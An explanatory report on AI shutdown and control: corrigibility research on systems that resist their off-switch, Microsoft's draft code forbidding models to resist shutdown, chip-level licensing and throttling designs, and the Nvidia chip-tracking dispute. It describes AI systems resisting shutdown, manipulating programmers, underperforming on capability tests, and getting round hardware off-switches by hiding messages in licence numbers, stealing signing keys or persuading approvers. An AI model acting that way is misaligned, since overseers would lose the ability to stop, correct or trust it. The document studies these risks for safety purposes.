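Exact indifference is also fragile for a more basic reason. If a system ranks every pair of outcomes consistently and is indifferent between being stopped and carrying on, a one-penny bonus for carrying on will make it prefer to carry on. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how easily such a bonus could arise. In a simple version of the indifference scheme, a system leaves its button alone if avoiding it has a slight disadvantage, but avoids it if it can use the button's parts or computing resources for something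 else. Keeping the system exactly indifferent at all times doesn't solve this, because its preferences then don't determine what it will do. The designers could let a person break every tie, but the system would then have to ask about every decision that affected its chance of shutdown, which would leave it little autonomy.

Soares and colleagues raise the possibility of giving up utility maximisation, though they don't know what would replace it. They also point out that "shut down" is hard to define for a system in the middle of a task. If the system is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the machinery at once could injure people nearby, while dismantling the site safely would require parts of the system to keep running for hours or days.

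### When the system has the wrong idea of what people want

The off-switch game doesn't need a carefully tuned reward, because the robot defers for the person's sake. But it relies on the robot being uncertain about the right things. Soares and colleagues had already raised this objection, using the example of a system that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction and is unsure only about what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. If its alarmed programmers tried to turn it off, it would resist, because it would treat their protests as information about what satisfies people, not as a reason to doubt its goal.

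Carey makes the same objection to the game's results with a numerical example. The system has no information about one fact about the person's preferences, which is equally likely to go either way. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the formula that converts this fact into a value, which would make a loss of 50 look like a gain of 54. The system doesn't account for this possible error.

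In 5 percent of cases, the formula is wrong and the fact triggers the error. The system then causes a loss of 50 whatever the person tells it, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The maximum gain in Carey's example is 2, so the person would be better off without the system. Adding a shutdown instruction does not change this, because the faulty system calculates a large gain from continuing and treats the instruction as a human mistake.

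The result is much better if the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction. The person can ask for a safe action worth 1 and, if the system does something else, order it to stop. This is worth 0.9 on average, because the system is sound nine times in ten and the person can stop it safely the tenth time. But if the system can find a way to avoid the point where the person can give the order, it does so, and the loss of 50 returns.

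Carey argues that a trial period can miss these errors because the test can have the same flaw it is meant to detect. In such a trial, the system would follow orders for a while, test whether its model predicts them, and defer permanently if it predicts badly. But if the system mistakenly gives a good action and a bad one the same label, it will predict the person's choices perfectly during the trial and then always perform the bad action.

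A supporter of the off-switch game can answer that its theorem still holds if the system is uncertain about everything relevant, including its own formulas. Carey accepts this but considers the necessary calculations intractable. Programmers would have to use shortcuts, and those shortcuts would need to be free of serious errors. This seems a strong objection to relying on uncertainty alone, because people need a stop button most when the rest of the design has failed. The objection is weaker when uncertainty is combined with other safeguards, since a system that usually defers will cause fewer emergencies.

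Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, that overrides the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to damage the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of its other programming is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is quite feasible to describe but doesn't give a design in the paper.

### A system too ready to stop

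Designers could try to avoid these problems by making the system extremely unsure of itself. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers conclude that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an under-confident one "will be ineffective".

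In the earlier example, suppose the action is still 80 percent likely to be good, but the robot thinks the chance is only 50 percent and the person errs 40 percent of the time. The robot values acting at −5 and deferring to the person at −1, so it switches itself off and gets 0, although acting has an expected value of 4 at the true odds.

A large reward for shutting down can have the same effect. In one of Carey's examples, the reward makes a faulty system shut down as intended, but it also makes a system that works properly shut down, so neither is useful.

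*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes using this tendency deliberately, by building systems whose goal is to be shut down. Such a system would press its own off-button if it gained access to it. This would act as a tripwire, because a system that worked out how to escape human control would use the opportunity to turn itself off. The paper acknowledges a major challenge, that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this danger is less serious than it looks. A system that presses the button itself does no harm, but guarding the button too well could encourage it to frighten someone else into pressing it, which may be harmful and is the behaviour that worried Soares and colleagues.

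If a system obeys a stop command from anyone, a competitor or a vandal can halt it, which could be dangerous in a hospital or a power station. The system, or something around it, therefore has to check who is giving the command.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in draft on September 14, 2026, would forbid the company's own models from resisting correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people, and neither users nor operators could override this rule (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Sub-agents, the secondary systems to which a model delegates work, would also have to obey shutdown instructions. The models would have to keep their reasoning visible and would not be allowed to expand their goals on their own initiative.

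These rules cover much of what Soares and colleagues meant by corrigibility, including the problem of the construction machinery. The draft also lets only authorised people stop a model. In principle this excludes the vandal, but someone still has to decide who is authorised and how the model can recognise them.

According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a model would have to count any breach of the code as a failure. This is meant to remove the coffee robot's incentive to disable its stop button, since coffee delivered that way would no longer count as a success. Soares and colleagues were sceptical of penalties for particular kinds of misconduct, because a capable system might look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalty didn't cover. They compared the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding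 a refrigerating element. A broad rule against resisting shutdown leaves fewer gaps than a list of forbidden actions, but it works only if the model interprets "resisting" as its makers do.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company would train its models on the code after a six-week public consultation, and Gibson reported that a revised version would guide development from 2027. Suleyman called the July attack on Hugging Face "a warning shot". BNN Bloomberg reported that the attack involved roughly 700 OpenAI agents. Microsoft also maintains that its AI is not conscious, although whether shutting down an AI system can wrong it is disputed. The draft is evidence of what Microsoft wants its models to do when someone tries to stop them, but only tests of models trained on the final code can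 show whether they do it.

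## Off-switches and speed limits built into AI chips

Microsoft's draft rules would restrain only models that follow them. A control built into the chip would work whether or not the model followed any rules, and it could also work on stolen chips, which no company's code of conduct covers. Two papers propose such controls, which exist only as designs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip that stops working when its licence runs out. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes one that keeps working but slows down on command.

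### A chip that needs permission to run

Petrie's design uses a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The chip runs only while the key holder keeps renewing its permission, so the key holder can stop a chip in an unknown place by refusing its next request. Petrie rejects the simplest off-switch, which would wait for a command to stop, because the command may never reach a smuggled chip. The chip may be in an unknown building with no internet connection and with shielding that blocks signals.

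Petrie puts the switch in thousands of small circuits called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each controls a small but necessary piece of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the block holds up its piece of the work.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to the key holder.
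3. If the key holder approves, they sign the number with a private key. The signed number is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero the block stops its piece of the work until a new licence arrives.

The signature relies on public-key cryptography, in which a private key makes signatures and a public key can only check them. The chip contains only the public key, so an attacker who read every circuit on it would find nothing that helps to forge a licence. The random number makes each licence good for one use. Without it, an owner could save one licence and reuse it whenever the allowance ran low. The number has 128 bits, or about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a block will practically never repeat one.

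The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. That could help in an emergency, because a data centre that officials had unplugged couldn't restart without the key holder's consent. But it would be a nuisance after an ordinary power cut. If each chip has 10,000 blocks, a cluster of 20,000 chips would need 200 million licences to return to full capacity.

The switch's speed depends on how much work each licence covers. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop lawful work. If a licence covers a week and the key holder decides at a random moment to stop renewing, a busy chip will run for another three and a half days on average. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were loose for about four days. Daily licences would cut the average to 12 hours, which is still slow compared with a system that can do damage in minutes, and would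 leave the owner at most a day to repair a connection. The design is much better suited to chips stolen or smuggled out of reach than to an emergency in progress.

Licensing also complicates isolation. Air-gapped chips can still get licences, because staff can carry the random numbers out and the licences back in on a storage device. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise describes licences that a chip can check offline. But every request takes data out of a sealed site, about 10 kilobytes by Petrie's estimate, which is roughly right for a chip with a thousand blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the random numbers alone would come to 160 kilobytes. Nobody can tell by looking whether a random-looking string hides a message, so a hostile system that could alter the numbers on their way out could send far more information than 20 yes-or-no answers would carry.

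### Ten thousand small locks

Petrie estimates that a circuit for checking signatures takes roughly 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, a whole block needs about 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks need 400 million. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would use about 0.5 percent of them.

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to defeat a computer's defenses, but with this many blocks, the attacker has to defeat thousands of separate circuits. The attacker also has to avoid damaging the ordinary circuits beside them, because one broken part can spoil the whole computation. Petrie also suggests putting several kinds of block in each chip, so that no single flaw unlocks everything. Some could number their requests with a built-in counter instead of a random number generator. Others could use signature methods designed to withstand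 quantum computers, or do without cryptography and ask for items from a long secret list that only the key holder also has.

The drawback is that if a chip needs all its blocks, one accidental fault can stop lawful work. Suppose each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Then about 1 percent of chips will have at least one faulty block, or around 200 in a cluster of 20,000. If the chance per block is one in 10,000, about 63 percent of chips will have a fault. Petrie acknowledges that faults could block legitimate use and expects manufacturers to control them with the methods they already use for a chip's other components. A design error would be worse than random failures, because every chip of that type would share it.

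Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protecting a small circuit against determined attackers takes extra space, power and design effort, which Petrie's figure largely leaves out. Space may be the smallest of these problems, since blocks four times as large would still take up only 2 percent of an H100. The design effort is harder to dismiss because the blocks are spread over the whole chip with no single barrier around them, so each has to withstand attack by itself.

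### One guarded processor

Petrie had earlier helped develop a different design, usually called FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. A sealed enclosure surrounds both, along with the chip's memory. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys that the device uses to prove its claims, and designers could also make it disable the chip permanently.

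All data and instructions pass through the extra processor, so it can do much more than count operations. It could certify how much compute went into a model without revealing the model. It could require a licence only for very large jobs, or keep a model's weights from leaving approved machines. It could also halt training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities, though Petrie and colleagues warn that developers might train a model to underperform on such tests. Petrie's security blocks only control whether the chip runs, although later versions might license particular models or tasks. Either kind of hardware could help enforce a compute cap, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

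FlexHEG can include a dead man's switch. The extra processor could require a software update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if none arrives. Whoever approves the updates can change the rules. This might be the chip's owner or a group of states that have to agree. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". They propose requiring several major states to approve every rule, and they describe a milder version that verifies claims about how people use the chips without enforcing any rules.

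Ansari thinks one enclosure would be easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it creates a single point of failure. It's also unclear how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic went through another processor. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider using three guard processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, although this may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip.

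The enclosure is also hard to engineer. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on the market had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware. Engineers would have to adapt that kind of protection to the shape and heat of an AI chip. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne regard an added cost of 1 to 2 percent as tolerable in typical conditions, 5 percent if regulations require it, and 20 percent if there is high-level support. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $100 million to $200 million, $500 million and $2 billion respectively.

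Even a perfect guard processor can't detect what people do with the results. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same on the chip whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Slowing the chip through its memory

Stopping a chip stops everything running on it, so Ma and Forzani, with two colleagues at Princeton University, looked for a way to slow a language model while leaving other work mostly alone. They targeted the chip's memory because arithmetic circuits can't work without data, and engineers can restrict the flow of data with simple additions to existing parts.

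A language model first reads the whole prompt, which lets the chip reuse the same data many times. It then writes its answer one small piece at a time, so the chip has to keep fetching data. The chip's processing cores share a cache, a fast memory for data needed often, and each core also has a small memory of its own. The researchers selected four controls, and the table gives the speed lost when each resource falls to one eighth of normal or, for the delay control, when the delay rises to eight times normal.

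| Control | What it does | Speed lost while reading | Speed lost while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | Closes part of the shared cache, so the chip fetches more from slower memory | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay | Holds each request to the cache for extra time | 3% | 80% |
| Cache output | Limits how often the cache can send data back | 66% | 19% |
| Core memory access | Limits how many sections of a core's own memory can be in use at once | 63% | 17% |

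No single control slows both reading and writing much, so the choice of control matters. If a task normally takes 100 minutes, with 10 spent reading and 90 writing, cutting the cache size would lengthen it to about 143 minutes, while adding the cache delay would lengthen it to about 460. Operators could combine two controls, but the effects of most pairs overlap, so the second adds less than it would alone. A few combinations involving the chip's external memory slow the chip more than their separate effects would suggest.

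The controls take effect within one clock cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. In the reading phase, it took about 5,000 cycles after a change to core memory access and 5,000 to 7,000 after a change to cache output. Changes to cache size took about 80,000, because data in the closed part of the cache remains usable until new data replaces it. At the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second, even 80,000 cycles last less than 0.06 milliseconds. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip for microseconds.) The researchers couldn't show the cache delay settling in the same way, because much of its effect builds up towards the end of the job.

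Ma and Forzani also tried the controls on six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. These generally slowed far less than the language model did, with one clear exception, a simulation program that relied heavily on core memory. Switching off processing cores, the more obvious way to slow a chip, slowed nearly everything. Each control would also need little extra hardware, roughly 10,000 one-bit storage cells or fewer.

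All of these slowdowns come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The researchers expect newer chips to respond similarly because they have the same basic kinds of memory, though the exact losses may differ. They tested only inference, so the results don't show how much the controls would slow training. The six programs they tested are also a small sample of what a data centre runs.

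### What a system can do at one fifth of its speed

An 80 percent loss of speed makes a job take five times as long. An attack that would have taken an hour takes five, which gives people four more hours to notice it. The benefit is smaller when dangerous actions come in quick succession. A gap of 10 seconds between actions becomes 50 seconds, which may be enough for monitoring software but not for officials who need hours to reach a decision.

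A system with access to more chips can make up the lost time. Five chips slowed to a fifth of normal speed can do as much as one full-speed chip if the work divides perfectly, but most work doesn't. Suppose a job takes 10 hours on one normal chip, including one hour of steps that must happen in order. On five slowed chips, those steps take five hours and the rest takes nine, or 14 hours in total. Ten slowed chips would finish in nine and a half hours, slightly faster than the normal chip. The speed limit therefore has to apply to most of the chips a system could reach, or someone has to limit how many it can use.

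A deeper cut would be harder to offset. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from RAND, an American research institute, in which a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1 percent of its normal performance, so it would take 100 of them to match one licensed chip.

The system could also switch to a smaller model that needs less from the chip. Ma and Forzani count this as a success, because a smaller model is less capable. That is reasonable if the harmful task needs a frontier model, but Ansari cites research showing that models well below the size regulators watch can pose significant risks.

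The Princeton design also doesn't detect dangerous behaviour, so the hardest decision, when to slow the chip, must be made some other way. Ma and Forzani suggest that a future chip might recognise dangerous behaviour itself, or that a trusted authority might send a signed command. Checking the signature would stop an impostor from slowing the chip, but it wouldn't stop someone from blocking the genuine command. Petrie chose a dead man's switch to avoid that problem.

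Off-switches and speed limits work better together. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes licences whose expiry can slow a chip instead of stopping it. Once its licence expired, a smuggled chip would become much less useful even if nobody found it. A hospital that lost its connection to the key holder would have slow computers until someone restored the connection, which is bad but better than having no computers.

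### Who could get past the hardware

Petrie's main goal is to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips by a secret project with about $1 billion to spend. A more ambitious goal is to resist a government that attacks the chips openly. Petrie considers attacks such as reusing licences, exploiting design flaws, physically tampering with the circuits, inducing errors and breaking the cryptography. An attacker might also insert a hidden weakness while the chip is being designed or made.

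Ansari sorts the attackers by their resources. Companies that want to avoid rules or fees will mostly look for flaws in software and licence checks, which existing protections can address in principle. Well-funded criminal groups may attack some chips physically. Governments have laboratories that can take a chip apart, but even they would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one by one. Ansari is more worried that a government could compromise the factory or the design, because every chip in a production run would then have the same hidden weakness. To address this, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

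Ansari concludes from this that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. For companies and criminals, breaking it must cost more than obeying the rules. For governments, tampering must leave traces that inspectors can find later, as international nuclear inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted material. This standard is sensible for a treaty, where the threat of discovery may deter cheating, but much weaker against an AI system that could do irreversible harm before the next inspection.

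Ma and Forzani avoid the question by assuming that nobody can alter the chip's hardware. If so, a model can't remove the speed limit by rewriting its own software. They also think it would gain little by adapting its programs to the slower memory, since the software they tested already adjusts itself well. But this assumes away much of what Petrie and Ansari consider the main difficulty.

An AI system might also avoid being shut off without tampering with the hardware, by stealing a signing key or persuading the people who approve licences that nothing is wrong. It might not need to do either, because a chip with a valid licence will run a hostile model just as it runs any other. If the key holder renews licences automatically and nobody raises an alarm, the off-switch never operates. Hardware can protect the off-switch from software, but someone still has to recognise when to use it.

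### Stolen and lost keys

Anyone who stole the private key could issue unlimited licences, so the off-switch would no longer restrain any chip that accepts that key. If every copy of the key were lost, nobody could issue another licence, and the chips would stop for good once their allowances ran out.

Guarding against the loss of a signing key can make theft easier, since each backup is another copy to steal. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign. If any three of five parties can issue a licence, a thief has to obtain three keys, and the system still works if two are lost. If all five must sign, theft is harder, but one lost key or one refusal stops every chip. Petrie also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't unlock them all.

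Petrie builds the public key into the chip's circuits, which protects it from tampering and mistakes. But if the key were compromised, recovery would be difficult because the manufacturer couldn't replace it on chips it had already sold.

Petrie leaves open who should hold the keys, but mentions national regulators or countries that have joined an international agreement as possibilities. The choice matters well beyond safety because a key holder could stop chips in other countries. There is already a political fight over remote disabling of Nvidia's chips.

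### From design to working hardware

Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of AI hardware and rated how close each is to use. Those already available include cloud companies' usage records, measurements of electricity use, physical inspections and export controls. Ansari rates off-switches in chips, FlexHEG and on-chip meters that count operations as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The lowest rating, "speculative", goes to a system in which several parties would have to cryptographically approve a large training run. Ansari rates remote slowing or disabling as requiring more research technically and as speculative politically.

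The ratings appeared in April 2026, before the Princeton study. The study supplies some of the missing engineering detail, but it is based on a simulation rather than a working prototype.

The most widely used estimate of development time comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that securing on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years if leading chip firms take part. According to Ansari, the report also estimates that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. If the firms began in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

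Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range by a different method. They allow 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an online article from about early 2026, gives 6 to 12 years for fully tamper-proof hardware in the major data centres. These estimates count from when chipmakers or funders begin a serious effort, so each year of delay makes the dates a year later.

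FlexHEG's supporters received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* found no active FlexHEG projects by the time it was published. It attributes the stall to high costs and little prospect of revenue. Petrie and Aarne had wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. That target now looks out of reach, and many of those data centres will probably contain chips without the new controls.

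Weaker versions could arrive sooner. Many chips already have security features that block unauthorised software, just as iPhones block unapproved apps. CNAS suggests using such features for a basic licence on exported AI chips, which would need only an update to the firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip's components. Later chips could show evidence of tampering, and eventually resist it. The early versions might deter an ordinary company, but CNAS warns that commercial security features usually aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

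### Chips already sold

Restraints built into new chips don't affect the chips that people already own, but the older chips' share of the world's computing power will fall quickly if production keeps growing as it has. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, the total would grow about 28-fold in four years, and the chips in use today would supply less than 4 percent of it.

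Old chips' share of total compute matters most in a race to train the largest model, where a developer with only old chips would fall behind. It matters much less to someone who has stolen a finished model, because today's chips can run today's models and, unless they wear out, will still be able to run them in four years. Ansari also notes that better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. An old chip without an off-switch may therefore become more useful to an attacker over time, even as old chips make up less of the total.

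Owners could add controls to some existing chips. Firmware updates are the quickest method, but chips accept only updates signed by their manufacturers, and controls added this way are less secure against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne also propose replacing the network card, which connects a chip to the rest of a data centre, with one that monitors traffic and enforces rules. This could work without the chipmaker's help, but an added part may be easier to disconnect than one built into the chip. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* also considers scrapping all older chips, which would be very expensive but may be the only option if nearly all AI hardware needs strong protection.

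## Chip tracking and remote disabling: the dispute over Nvidia's chips

Trade policy may produce the first controls that a government requires on AI chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, smugglers evade those limits, and Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips end up. The checks wouldn't stop a dangerous AI system, but the dispute over them is the best evidence so far of how buyers, sellers and rival governments react to proposals to keep a connection to a chip after its sale.

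### Export controls and smuggling

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and tightened the rules a year later. Ansari points out that the rules depend on knowing who uses a chip after its sale and whether anyone has moved it through a third country, but provide no way to find out. The rules have also changed repeatedly. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 2026 the US government was allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, while Congress was preparing to block sales of the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

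Smugglers typically claim that chips are going to a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then reship them to China. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that this works because exporters can't compare the declared destination with the chip's actual location. (GeoComply sells location checks, so it would benefit from their wider use.) A 2025 CNAS report on chip smuggling estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

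The US government has since stepped up enforcement. In November, Nash reported that federal investigators were looking into unlawfully rerouted chips and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms (*Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, 2026). A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

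In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking the company's advanced chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. His admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because Nvidia had strong reasons to deny it, but it doesn't show how many chips got through or whether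 Nvidia should have noticed.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also raised the problem of remote access. In his opening statement, he cited reports that Chinese developers use chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tracking can't solve this problem because the chips may be where the exporter said they would be.

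### How a chip can prove where it is

Satellite positioning works badly inside a data centre, and the signals are easy to fake. The usual proposal is to time a message instead:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

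No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore. The island of Hainan, off China's southern coast, is almost 2,000 km away, and light would need about 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A 10-millisecond reply therefore proves that the chip is not in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

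Real networks give looser bounds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and routers delay messages. The chip also takes time to sign, and each millisecond adds 150 km to the bound. A chip in Bangkok is only about 1,400 km from Singapore, but if its reply takes 30 milliseconds, the reply shows only that the chip is within 4,500 km of Singapore, a range that includes Shanghai. Putting servers close to the approved data centres would tighten the bound, since a reply within 2 milliseconds would place the chip within 300 km of the server.

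These delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. A smuggler could use a computer in Singapore to pass messages to a chip in Shanghai, but the reply would arrive late because the signal would still have to make the whole trip. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's private key and install it on a computer near the server, and each stolen key would fake the location of only one chip. Petrie's off-switch isn't vulnerable to this kind of theft, because its chips contain only a public key.

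A failed check doesn't show where a chip is. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, but a broken cable or an air-gapped laboratory would also stop it from responding. Suppose an exporter has 100,000 chips abroad, smugglers have taken 500 of them, and 1 percent of the rest go silent each month for innocent reasons. Inspectors would receive about 1,500 alarms, and only a third would involve smuggled chips. Owners can repair innocent faults, so a chip that stays silent for several months is more suspicious.

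Checking a chip's location, unlike disabling it, only gives officials information, which they can use to decide whether to send an inspector, stop selling to the customer or prosecute someone. To stop the chip remotely, its makers would have to add something else, such as a circuit that needs a regularly renewed licence. Geofencing combines the two, so that a chip stops working outside an approved area. In the example above, automatic disabling would shut off about 1,000 lawful chips a month.

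### What the Chip Security Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reported. In June, Huizenga offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a much longer but considerably milder text, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

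| Provision | Bill of May 2025 | Text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| What exported chips need | A way to verify their location | A reliable way to detect illegal diversion, such as inspections, company attestations or timed messages |
| Reports of diverted chips | The Commerce Department must require them | The department may require reports of failed checks |
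| Disabling | The department must study ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | No instruction to require a kill switch or geofencing |
| Waiver | None | Available if the checks unduly burden US competitiveness and meet other conditions |

The original bill clearly allowed for a remote-disabling requirement. After the study, the Commerce Department would have had to require whatever extra mechanisms it judged appropriate, possibly including one that altered a stolen chip. The June text specifies that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, but it does not ban one. It uses the same wording for location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware, so the first checks would probably rely on software, firmware or inspectors.

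If owners knew when to expect inspections, they could also evade them more easily than a timed message. Rehman, who writes as a non-expert, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March version called for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors came. The June text has the same wording. Officials could fix this when they write the detailed rules.

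By December 9, 2026, House leaders had put the Act in their final version of the defence bill, alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which contains the Blackwell ban. The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the package within days, though the final wording may differ from June's. Under the June timetable, a law signed at the end of December 2026 would bring the first requirement by the end of 2027. The department would then review the checks each year, and the first stronger checks could come as late as the end of 2030. None of these rules would apply to chips inside the United States, so they would do little about a runaway system in an American data centre.

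### Beijing's questions and Nvidia's answer

The proposal had consequences in China long before Congress was ready to vote on it. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers with reduced performance to comply with the US rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown features.

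Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Five days after the summons, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a company blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* The post was addressed as much to Washington as to Beijing. Reber argued that a control built permanently into a chip creates a single point of failure, and that no backdoor can be reserved for well-meaning users, because hackers and hostile governments will look for it too. He likened a chip that has a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He rejected phone features that find or erase a lost device as a precedent, because owners can choose whether to turn them on.

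Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency designed to encrypt telephone calls while still letting the government listen. The government announced the chip in 1993 and planned to split a copy of each chip's key between two federal agencies, which would combine the halves when investigators had legal authority. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the encryption while preventing the government from decrypting the messages. The part of each message that identified the key had a checksum with only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could keep trying false identifiers until one passed. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

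The comparison is fair in one respect, since customers had little reason to pay for a product that served someone else. It supports Reber's warning about hostile outsiders less well, because Blaze's method let users escape surveillance but didn't let strangers listen in. A location check differs from both Clipper and a kill switch because it doesn't expose the customer's data or let anyone control the chip.

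The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects to the check itself, arguing that required location features would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. Software that answers messages from outside can have flaws, though a program that only signs numbers can be very small, which leaves less room for them. The records may be the greater risk, because both versions of the bill would let the Commerce Department keep a list of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. Foreign intelligence services would be eager to steal that list.

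Supporters of the bill argue that the checks would also help lawful buyers. According to the 2025 bill, better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export rules and larger shipments to more countries. A data centre in Malaysia might accept location checks to avoid a long wait for a licence. Supporters can also reply that Nvidia's chips already depend on a central key, which Nvidia uses to sign the only firmware they accept. A thief with that key could do serious damage whether or not the chips reported their location. But an owner can usually decide when to install an update, and a mandatory off-switch would remove that choice.

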